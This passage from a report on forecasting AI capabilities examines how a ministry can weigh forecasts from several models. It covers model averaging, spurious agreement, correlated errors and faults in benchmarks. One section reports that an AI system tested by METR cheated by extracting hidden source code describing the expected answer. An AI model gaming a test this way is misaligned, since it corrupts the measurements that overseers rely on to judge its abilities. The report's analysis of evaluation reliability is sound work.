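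With few settled forecasts, the result of one old question can reverse the decision on whether to order a 200 million network. Suppose the trend line, now at 55%, and the expert panel, now at 8%, start with equal weights, and that on an earlier question the trend line gave 70% and the panel 10%. If the earlier event happened, the trend line's weight rises to 87.5% and the combined forecast for the network is 49%. If it didn't happen, the trend line's weight falls to 25% and the combined forecast is just under 20%.

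This instability fades as forecasts accumulate. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and compare a model that always gives it a 70% chance with one that always gives 50%. If the event happens in seven of the first ten cases, the better model has 2.3 times the weight of the other. If it happens in 70 of the first 100, the better model has about 3,700 times the weight. A meteorologist who gives a chance of rain each day has 100 results in just over three months. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian model averaging has produced well-calibrated probabilities in weather forecasting, with narrower ranges than the raw ensembles. Even *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, which rejects averaging for hurricane insurance, accepts it where uncertainty is known to be small, data are plentiful and different scoring rules give similar results.

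Capability forecasting meets none of those conditions yet. The AI Futures Project's simulation gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR later estimated at Anthropic. A model that had given it 40% would have gained at least tenfold in weight relative to the simulation from that one episode, even though METR's estimate was very uncertain. The weights also compare the listed models only with each other. If all of them are wrong, the method will eventually give almost all the weight to the least bad one, and the combined forecast will look far more certain than it should. For now, giving each model an equal vote is cruder, but a single result is less likely to distort the count.

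### Agreement on rankings

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were close to a consensus that the field will need several risk models and that this is a strength, partly because different policy questions need different models. A model for checking whether a risk has crossed a threshold should be most precise near that threshold, while a model for choosing between safeguards must represent how each safeguard interrupts an attack.

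The other reason was that comparing models provides evidence about their estimates and assumptions. When models with different assumptions give similar estimates, confidence in those estimates should rise. When the estimates diverge, a comparison can show which assumptions cause the difference. Jackson and colleagues add that agreement between models may matter more for a decision than their absolute accuracy. They consider it a positive sign, for example, if two models rank three safeguards in the same order, even when the models give very different figures for annual damage.

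If models agree on which safeguard is best, a ministry that has already decided to spend money can use that agreement to choose where to spend it, but not to decide whether to spend anything. Suppose one model estimates annual damage at 50 million and another at 900 million, and both estimate that the best safeguard would cut the damage by 40%. The safeguard would save 20 million a year according to the first model and 360 million according to the second. If it costs 100 million a year, buying it is justified only under the higher estimate. The models may also agree on the ranking because both use the same borrowed assumption, such as the 40%, in which case the ministry learns nothing new from their agreement.

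Jackson and colleagues similarly say that enforcing a threshold may call for conservative, upper-bound estimates, while choosing between safeguards may need only a rough direction. They also suggest combining risk models through Bayesian model averaging, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that nobody can check the models against outcomes, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened. The paper proposes partial substitutes, such as varying an input to see how much the result changes. Those checks can expose a fragile model, but they can't provide a record of accuracy from which to calculate the averaging weights.

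### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Models can also support the same action for contradictory reasons. Suppose analysts extend two capability models with estimates of what the new network would achieve.

The fast model puts the probability of the ability at 30%. If AI systems gain the ability, the network prevents a loss of 1 billion at a cost of 200 million, a gain of 800 million. If they don't, the ministry has wasted the 200 million. The slow model puts the probability at 10%. It assumes that AI systems with the ability would get through the new network as well, so the ministry would waste its 200 million in that case. Without such AI systems, the network would keep out human intruders and prevent losses of 240 million, a gain of 40 million. The expected gains from ordering are:

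- fast model: 0.3 × 800 − 0.7 × 200 = 100 million
- slow model: 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16 million

Ordering is the better choice under both models, but it gains under one model in the cases where it loses under the other. If the fast model is right about the probability and the slow model is right about the network, ordering loses 32 million on average. If the reverse is true, it loses 100 million.

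Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement of this kind spurious unanimity. He criticises the Pareto principle in economics, which holds that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a bridge to a rich neighbour, paid for by an international organisation. One group wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to end a way of life it considers backward. The rest want it because they expect too little traffic to threaten that way of life, which they value. Mongin argues that the organisation should not use this unanimity as a case for funding the bridge, because the preferences carry weight only through the reasons behind them, and those reasons conflict. He concludes only that the unanimity doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea.

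Mongin also shows that such cases are common. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, they arise whenever two people hold different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. Someone can then always construct a choice on which the two people agree for opposite reasons.

There is still a case for acting on the agreement. If the ministry were sure that either the fast or the slow model was right in every part, ordering would be the better choice in both cases. Planners who look for measures that do well across many futures reason this way. But ordering could be the wrong choice if one model is right about AI systems and the other about the network. The ministry has little reason to rule this out, since different specialists would normally make those two estimates.

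Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a less demanding test than agreement on reasons. It accepts a unanimous preference only if some single belief could lead everyone to hold it. In one of their examples, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. Each stakes a dollar and expects to finish with $1.33. Both want the bet, but it fails the test because no single probability would lead both to expect a gain. In another example, an inventor who gives her company a 90% chance of success offers half the profit to an investor who gives it 30%. Despite their disagreement, the deal passes because it would suit both if they shared either probability.

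The fast and slow models fail this test because no probability makes ordering worthwhile under both. The probability would have to be above 20% with the fast model's gains and losses and below 16.7% with the slow model's.

However, the test needs care outside economics. Gilboa and colleagues allow people's values to differ because tastes can't be mistaken. The gains and losses in the two models are factual claims about whether a network keeps intruders out, and they are wrong in at least one model. Suppose the slow model's network gained 100 million by stopping human intruders. Ordering would then pay at any probability below 33%, so a shared probability of 25% would satisfy the test, though the models would still contradict each other about the network. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that the test may also be too narrow for people who don't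 hold a single set of probabilities, as is common under deep uncertainty.

The ministry can avoid the clash between the fast and slow models by comparing each model's probability with a threshold instead of counting the acts the models recommend. With a threshold of 20%, the fast model's 30% counts in favour of the order and the slow model's 10% counts against it.

Even agreement on a probability can mislead, as Mongin shows with an urn. In a version where one ball in ten is white, two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer asks each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew white answers 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white, and someone who drew black answers 90%. If both answer 10%, every weighted average of their answers is 10%. But an observer who knows the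 set-up can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. The two people would conclude the same if they heard each other's answers. Members of a forecasting panel can likewise correct one another by sharing their evidence, although this makes their forecasts less independent.

Models can also produce matching probabilities for contradictory reasons. The ministry's question requires an AI system to break into the network and then hold it for seven days. Suppose one model gives a 90% chance that some AI system will be able to break in by the deadline, and a one-in-three chance that, if so, it will also be able to stay. Another model gives a one-in-three chance of breaking in and a 90% chance of staying. Both final probabilities are 30%, so both models count as votes for the order. But the probability is 81% if the higher estimate is right at each step, and 11% if the lower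 one is, in which case the ministry should not issue the order. To detect this disagreement, the ministry has to collect the estimates for each step along with the final probability, and recalculate the result with the models' estimates swapped.

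## Why errors that models share weaken their agreement

Swapping estimates between models reveals the steps on which they disagree, but not an error they all make. If every capability model in the ensemble relies on the same faulty assumption, they can agree at every step and still be wrong. Ten agreeing models are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations, and the ministry needs some idea of how much weaker.

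### Correlated errors and the effective number of models

Suppose each of *n* models forecasts how many months remain until the ability arrives, and each model's errors average zero in the long run, with variance σ² (the mean squared error). If the errors are independent, forecasts that are too early partly cancel those that are too late, and the average forecast has an error variance of σ²/*n*.

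Related errors cancel less. The correlation *r* between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. When every pair has the same positive correlation, each error behaves like the sum of two parts. One part is common to all the models and has variance *r*σ². The other is peculiar to one model and has variance (1 − *r*)σ². Averaging shrinks the second part and leaves the common part untouched:

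variance of the average = *r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*n* = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

An average of *m* independent models would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models,

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As *n* grows, *m* approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*, so at that correlation any number of models counts as no more than two independent ones.

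| Correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 50 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If a single model is typically off by 12 months, the average of ten models with independent errors is typically off by 3.8 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten is typically off by 8.9 months, and even the average of a thousand would be off by about 8.5.

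Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly. If the errors of ten models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ten are equivalent to about 1.8 independent models, and an eleventh of the same kind adds less than 0.02. A model whose errors were uncorrelated with the others' would raise the total to about 2.8, if the ministry gave it enough weight.

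The same formula applies to votes, because the share of models voting yes is an average of ones and zeros. Suppose each of ten models is right 80% of the time and the agreement threshold is at least 60% voting yes. When yes is the right answer, independent models fall short of the threshold about 3% of the time. If the models all copy a single answer in half of all cases, the correlation between their votes is 0.5 and they fall short 12% of the time, compared with a 20% error rate for a single model.

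### A flaw that may affect every model

The formula requires a known correlation and errors that average out over many forecasts. The ministry also faces the risk that an unnoticed flaw pushes every model's forecast in the same direction.

To keep the arithmetic short, let each model give a plain yes or no on whether the ability will arrive within 24 months. Before consulting them, the ministry considers the two outcomes equally likely. There is a 10% chance of a common flaw that makes every model give a yes whatever the truth. Without the flaw, each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* models give a yes is then

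- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ if the ability will arrive in time
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ if it won't.

Since the prior odds are even, the probability that the capability will arrive after a unanimous yes is the probability of a unanimous yes if it arrives, divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of a unanimous yes if it doesn't.

| Models, all giving a yes | Probability of arrival if no flaw is possible | Probability of arrival with a 10% chance of a flaw | Probability that the flaw is present |
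|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% | 18% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 30% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 66% | 67% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 52% | 95% |

Confidence in a unanimous yes peaks at three models and then falls. Without the flaw, ten models that are each right 80% of the time will all say yes only 11% of the time when the ability is coming, whereas models with the flaw will all say yes every time. The more yeses there are in a row, the more likely it is that the flaw produced them. If it did, the answers contain no information, and the ministry is left with its original estimate of 50%.

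Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police identity parades. They took error rates from an experiment with witnesses and added a 1% chance that the parade was biased, in which case witnesses would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The probability of guilt began to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reached 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous identifications were weaker evidence of guilt than three. They also cite an old rule of Jewish law that required a court of 23 judges to acquit any defendant they unanimously found guilty.

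In the ministry's example, a single no would rule out the flaw, so the probability of arrival would be above 99.9% with nine yeses and one no, compared with 66% with ten yeses. The difference is smaller if the flaw only makes each model 95% likely to give a yes. The probability then peaks at 99% with seven yeses out of ten and falls to 90% with nine and 72% with ten.

Gunn and colleagues conclude that a rule based on a probability threshold needs an upper limit as well as a lower one where such failures are possible. The ministry should not copy this literally, because if unanimity blocked the order, anyone could unblock it by adding a model that always votes no. In these calculations, a no vote is evidence against a common flaw only because the flaw would have made that model vote yes. A model built to vote no would do so whether or not the flaw were present, so its vote provides no such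 evidence. It would be more sensible to treat unanimity as a reason to look for a common flaw before issuing the order.

Whether the fall in confidence changes the decision depends on the prior. If the ministry starts at even odds, the probability never drops below 50%, well above the 20% at which ordering the network breaks even, so it would still order. If the ministry starts at 10%, three unanimous models would raise the probability to 37%, enough to justify ordering. Ten unanimous models would raise it only to 18%, and the ministry would not order.

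These results also assume that a flawed model is completely uninformative. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the flawed answers still depended slightly on the truth, confidence would fall at first and then rise again as more answers came in. An ensemble of ten or twenty capability models is probably too small to benefit from the later rise. The flaw could also make every model answer no, in which case unanimous reassurance would deserve the same suspicion.

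### Dependence among climate models

Climate scientists can measure how far their models share errors, because they have decades of observations to check them against. In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) studied 24 models from the collection behind the IPCC's 2007 report. For 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloud cover and wind, they mapped the differences between each model's climate and the observed climate of 1979 to 1999. The error maps of two models typically had a correlation between 0.2 and 0.6.

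They then removed from each map the pattern the models shared and estimated how many independent models the remaining errors represented. One method gave about 9 and the other about 7.5. When they left the shared pattern in, the second method gave only 3 or 4. The first method removes most of the shared pattern automatically. The lower figure is more relevant to an agreement threshold because the shared error moves every model the same way.

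Even the lower figure may overstate how many independent models the ensemble contains. The second method counts distinct patterns of error, and for *n* models whose errors all have correlation *r* with one another, it gives *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*²). Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 would count as 3.1 by that measure, but as 1.8 by the formula for the precision of an average, which does not square the correlation. An "effective number" therefore means little unless its author states what it measures. The effective number also varied with the quantity under study, from about 3 to about 15 after the common pattern was removed.

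Copying between models explains only part of this similarity. Nine pairs of climate models had closely matching errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared computer code. When Pennell and Reichler dropped six of these near-duplicates, the effective number of models rose by less than 10%. They conclude that models across the whole ensemble have similar errors, and they suggest similar resolutions, numerical methods and simplifications as plausible causes.

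In *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) review attempts to measure dependence between models and warn that agreement within an ensemble may not imply a robust result. They describe a test of the idea that models scatter independently around the truth. If they did, the ensemble average would converge on the observations as more models were added. Knutti and colleagues found in 2010 that the average did not appear to converge this way.

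Two models that both represent a well-understood process correctly will agree about it, so a ministry that penalised every similarity would penalise accuracy. Abramowitz and colleagues want models to be independent only where observations don't settle how to represent a process.

Correlated errors don't always mean that models share assumptions or flaws. Climate models, for example, all miss the same chance events in the real climate. If the models and the real climate vary randomly by the same amount around the same average, the errors of two completely independent models will have a correlation of 0.5, because each error includes the real climate's random departure from that average. Forecasts of AI capabilities would likewise all miss in the same direction if a laboratory made a lucky discovery, and averaging them wouldn't remove that error.

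For general use, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend taking one model from each institution, with exceptions for near-copies at different institutions and for very different models at the same one. Leaving out duplicates can make an ordinary average more informative. Suppose ten models are equally accurate. Seven come from one institution and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, while the other three have errors unrelated to those of any other model. The average of all ten is only as informative as an average of 2.1 independent models. If the ministry keeps one of the seven and the other three, the average is as informative as one of four independent models. But this corrects only for similarities between models from the same institution, and Pennell and Reichler's result suggests that most of the common error would remain.

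### Whether agreement confirms anything

Philosophers of science disagree about whether agreement among such models is a reason to believe the result. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, considers whether agreement makes a result likely to be true, significantly increases confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure against mistakes. She finds that none of the arguments she examines establishes any of these for interesting claims about future climate, given the models of the time.

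To conclude from the models' agreement that a claim is probably true, we need a reason to trust the ensemble as a whole, such as a good record on similar questions or a strong chance that at least one of its models is right. If one model is certain to be right, any answer they all share must be correct, but usually nobody can guarantee that the ensemble contains such a model. For agreement just to raise our confidence in the claim, the models only need to be more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. In the common-flaw example, a unanimous yes from three models is 5.2 times as likely if the ability will arrive as if it won't. With twenty models the ratio is only 1.1, so their agreement barely raises confidence.

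Parker shows only that certain arguments lack the premises they need. The claims they support could still be true, and agreement could still count as evidence in some cases. Her conclusion also depends on the state of the models, so evidence that their errors were independent would weaken it.

The range of results in an ensemble also understates the uncertainty, because models nobody has built might give results outside it. Abramowitz and colleagues stress that the climate simulations they review do not span the full uncertainty. Planners can still use results inside the range to identify dangers, even if the models are not independent, as long as each model is credible enough for its result to count as a real possibility. If ten capability models all put the probability of the ability between 25% and 35%, the ministry should take that range seriously, but its narrowness gives no grounds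 for excluding 5% or 80%.

Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends a kind of agreement that requires more than matching results. The models must share a causal core, such as the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy, but differ in other assumptions, each with its own support from observation or experiment. They must also reproduce something that has already happened. Her main case is 14 climate models, run 58 times in all, that include greenhouse gases and reproduce the warming of the late twentieth century. She argues that this success and the evidence for the varied assumptions together support the causal core.

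Without evidence for the assumptions, Lloyd's argument reduces to a count of matching outputs, which she does not defend. Her argument also concerns the causes of past events, and a cause may not be a good predictor. Exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, yet by her account it is a poor predictor of who will fall ill. Lloyd and Parker can therefore both be right. Capability models that reproduced past progress might support the claim that more computing power makes AI systems more capable, while giving little support to a forecast that a particular ability will arrive within 24 months.

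In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach rejects the usual formal definitions of diversity among methods and proposes one based on explanation. On his account, a new method adds support when it can separate the favoured explanation of the earlier results from a rival one. Suppose two trend lines based on test scores both give a yes. A rival explanation is that AI systems have become better at tests without becoming better at breaking into defended networks. A third trend line based on other test scores would give a yes under either explanation, so it adds little. A model based on recorded attacks against defended networks would probably give a no if the rival explanation were correct, so a yes from that model would count against the rival explanation.

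This approach is more useful to the ministry than a general demand for independence, because it indicates which model to commission next. Winsberg (2021), in *What does robustness teach us in climate science*, considers an explanatory account the best candidate for understanding varied evidence about the climate. But somebody has to think of the rival explanation first, so the approach can't protect against a flaw that nobody suspects. It also works better for experiments than for models, because the world determines an experiment's result, while a model's result follows from its assumptions, including any that every modeller left unchanged. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account for agreement among models.

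Dethier (2024) thinks Parker is generally right but finds an important class of exceptions. He argues that agreement is unreliable when the claims under consideration can be true together, as with overlapping ranges. A range can contain every model's result and still become less likely. Suppose the ministry expects the ability in about 12 months, with a standard deviation of 6 months, which gives a 98% chance of arrival within 24. Ten models then all give 23 months, and their combined result has a standard deviation of 2 months. Every model supports arrival within 24 months, but the forecasts move the ministry's estimate close to that deadline, so its probability of arrival by then falls to 87%, a drop that a count of supporting models would not show.

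### Flaws that appear only under new conditions

With enough settled forecasts, the ministry could estimate the correlation between its models' errors and discount their votes accordingly. Abramowitz and colleagues mention a rough rule of ten data points per model for simple regressions, which would mean 100 settled forecasts for an ensemble of ten. A short record can also miss a recurring flaw. If a shared flaw spoils one forecast in ten, there is a 35% chance that it spoils none of the first ten.

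A longer record wouldn't reveal a flaw that hasn't yet affected the models' results. Two climate models can behave alike in the present climate, perhaps because their developers tuned them to the same observations, but respond very differently to a large rise in greenhouse gases. Models with unrelated errors today may also all omit a process that becomes important only in a warmer world. For the ministry, the equivalent would be an assumption that held in every past test, such as that no defender fights back. Past errors can't show how the models would behave if that assumption failed.

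Because climate scientists have no observations of the future, they treat one model's simulated future as the truth and test whether the other models, adjusted using that model's simulated past, can predict it. This test can catch an adjustment that works only on past data. In one case that Abramowitz and colleagues describe, choosing models for their accuracy on average temperatures also improved predictions of the simulated future, but choosing them for accuracy on temperature trends did not. However, if all the models omit the same process, the simulated truth omits it too, and every model can pass the test. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore regard these tests as necessary but not sufficient.

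The common-flaw example shows how wrong the ministry could be if it relied on a good record. If all the earlier questions arose under conditions in which the flaw could not operate, the ten models' past errors would show no correlation, and the ministry would treat the models as independent when it applied the formula. After a unanimous yes, it would put the probability of arrival above 99.9%, but a 10% chance of the flaw under the new conditions lowers that to 66%. The 10% can't be calculated from the record, so someone has to judge it from the models' assumptions and from how much the new conditions differ from those in which the models have been tested.

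## Finding and allowing for shared errors in capability models

To judge how likely a shared flaw is, the ministry can start with what its capability models have in common. Many of them use the same few measurements of AI systems, and a small community of researchers builds and reviews the models.

### Where capability models overlap

Sarma and colleagues take both sides on whether forecasting methods are independent. In their key findings, they call expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power "independent", and argue that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in all of them. In a later chapter, they warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

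Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power can share errors because they all respond to the same news. Their methods do differ, since a survey collects opinions while a model based on computing power projects spending and efficiency. But the review notes that prediction markets often move to earlier dates soon after the release of a major AI system. The experts in the next survey have seen the same release, and modellers include the same burst of progress in their inputs. All three methods are right to move if that burst is a good guide to the future, but they will all be wrong in the same direction if it was a one-off. The shared shift is good evidence that progress has beaten expectations, but the ministry shouldn't count it as three separate pieces of evidence.

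The review also cites as confirmation "an independent European policy assessment" that described AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. This confirmation is even weaker, because the assessment reviewed the same evidence and RAND published it.

Different kinds of forecast in an ensemble can depend on METR's task suite. Trend lines extend its results directly, the AI Futures Project built its simulation around them, and panels forecast them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted the longest METR horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026. Their medians were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, compared with 1.5 hours at the time of the forecasts. A fault in METR's measurements would affect all three forecasts. The groups agreed much less about when AI would complete eight-hour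 tasks at 80% success, with median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

Most capability models also assume that spending on computing power will keep rising, even when this assumption is unstated. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading AI systems has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so any trend fitted to those years has that growth built in. The review largely assumes that investment will continue, though it considers a halt plausible, for example if credit tightens or the public turns against AI. Investment does not independently confirm the forecasts, because the firms that spend the most often make the boldest predictions, and the spending and predictions help to justify each other.

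The people who build and review these models are also connected. Cotra developed Biological Anchors for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that also published Davidson's model. Sarma and colleagues review the work of Cotra and Kokotajlo and thank both for feedback. Such connections are expected in a young field with few modellers, and they don't make any forecast wrong, but they make it easier for an assumption that everyone finds natural to go unchallenged.

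### Faults in the shared measurements

Until March 2026, METR's method for fitting its success curves included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones. Every capability model that used the old figures shared this error. However, a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, it delays a forecast by little more than a month.

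Other reasonable choices change the estimates more. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and when it left out the public ones, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. At the same pace of growth, that is about three months of progress. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can change the result. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems, which suggests forecasts based on the published figures may predict capabilities too early.

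The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. The longest tasks probably take people less time than listed, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might cut the leading AI systems' time horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. A forum critique, *How to game the METR plot*, adds that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading systems' horizons fell in 2025. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have trained towards them without meaning to.

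How cheating is scored can make a much larger difference. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public AI system it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

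The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is over 18 months, which is as long as the ministry needs to build its network. The usual scoring may also be wrong for the ministry's purpose, because getting at hidden files is more like breaking into a network than failing a test.

METR used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading AI systems. This is sensible, but a forecaster can't then use that conclusion as new evidence for the trend.

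Combining benchmarks does not remove the problem if several of them are faulty. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that the contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced a result on the benchmark. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

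SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* estimated its error rate at 5% to 10%. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that AI systems often failed, and The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those problems, about 82 in total, alone make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading AI systems had seen some of the problems in training. Bad tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a fixed adjustment in one direction can't correct a forecast based on these scores.

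### Forecasters who miss together

Faulty measurements can make forecasts too early, but forecasters have also collectively underestimated progress. In late 2025, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted results on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five.

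The Forecasting Research Institute had found earlier that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three other benchmarks. It also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have known outcomes, on subjects including AI, bioweapons and renewable energy. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. A ministry that consults both groups gets two kinds of expertise, but both may still make the same mistake about AI.

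Epoch AI's review of 2025 provides some contrary evidence. It covers a survey in which 421 people made forecasts around the start of the year. Most of them heard about the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of its organiser, AI Digest.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Best result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
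| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

These forecasters did fairly well, and their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. But they were an unusual group, half of whom expected AI systems to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their largest percentage-point miss was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to the ministry's question, where their forecast was 20 points too low. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of 16 billion dollars, but the actual figure was 30.4 billion. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so good forecasts of test scores are weak evidence that someone's date for human-level AI is right.

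The blog Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from forecasting experts for the repeated underestimates. Some think there was a single large failure, because AI abilities tend to rise together and one surprise about the pace of progress from 2022 to 2026 would have spoiled many forecasts. Others suspect that superforecasters' usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting them slightly doesn't suit AI. The ministry has reason to move future forecasts earlier only if the second explanation is right. The record isn't yet enough to tell which is right, because dozens of missed questions may amount to one independent test.

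Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, though they too have underestimated AI progress. A ministry could add ten of them to its ensemble at little cost.

Forecasts from several AI systems would add much less information than their number suggests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between pairs was 0.77, and it was 0.78 on the 414 questions left after removing possible leaks from training data. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The three AI systems count as about 1.2 independent forecasters under the formula for the effective number of models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1.

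As with the climate models, part of this correlation comes from events that no forecaster could have foreseen. The human range comes from earlier work on other questions, but it includes the same effect, so it gives a rough idea of how much of the 0.77 is unusual.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that when two language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were both individually accurate. An ensemble of better AI forecasters may therefore be less varied. Instructions don't easily restore the variety. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that an AI forecaster asked to adopt a fast-progress view raises all its estimates about AI without working out what the view implies.

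AI systems can also bring shared errors into the human literature. Sarma and colleagues drafted most of their review with three AI systems from different developers. They watched for shared blind spots and noticed no bias in a particular direction. They also checked every citation against its source, which is a better safeguard than comparing drafts from AI systems that tend to make the same mistakes.

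### A procedure for finding shared errors

The ministry can begin with a register of each model's data, main assumptions and authors. For some published models it might look like this.

| Capability model | Data | Main assumptions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR trend line | About 230 METR tasks | Growth continues | METR |
| AI Futures Project simulation | METR results and judgments about research speed | No deliberate slowdown | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead |
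| Epoch Capabilities Index trend | Scores on many benchmarks | A point means the same at every level | Epoch AI |
| Biological Anchors, updated | Brain estimates, spending and efficiency | Matching the brain's computing power is enough | Cotra |
| Expert panel | Whatever members have read, including METR's results | Varies by member | Forecasting Research Institute |

The next step is to group the models by common origin. Suppose the ministry's own ensemble now has ten models, with the invented forecasts below. Five of the models use METR's tasks.

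| Capability model | Main data | Forecast | If test success has a 50% chance of carrying over | If spending has a 25% chance of stalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line from 2019 | METR tasks | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| Trend line from 2023 | METR tasks | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Trend line from 2024 | METR tasks | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| First simulation | METR tasks | 64% | 32% | 48% |
| Second simulation | METR tasks | 36% | 18% | 27% |
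| Capability index | Other benchmarks | 16% | 8% | 12% |
| Computing-power model | Brain and spending estimates | 26% | 26% | 19.5% |
| Attack-record model | Recorded attacks | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Expert panel | Judgment | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Prediction platform | Judgment | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Models above 20% | | 6 | 4 | 4 |

With an agreement threshold of 60%, the six models above 20% are just enough for the ministry to order the network. Each of the last two columns removes one shared assumption. Six of the models assume that success on tests carries over to a defended network. If the chance of that is only 50%, and the ability otherwise misses the deadline, their forecasts halve and two yes votes are lost. Eight models assume that spending continues. A 25% chance of a stall that delays the ability past the deadline also removes two yes votes. The forecasts from the panel and the platform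 stay the same in both columns because their members can already allow for these risks, so lowering them would count the same risks twice.

Removing one assumption at a time shows the ministry which ones its decision depends on. Here, removing either one can reverse the order, and removing both leaves only two models above 20%. The 50% and the 25% are judgments, so the ministry should also find the point at which the result changes. The order fails as soon as it loses one yes vote, which first happens when the chance of a stall reaches about 17% and the trend line from 2019 falls to 20%.

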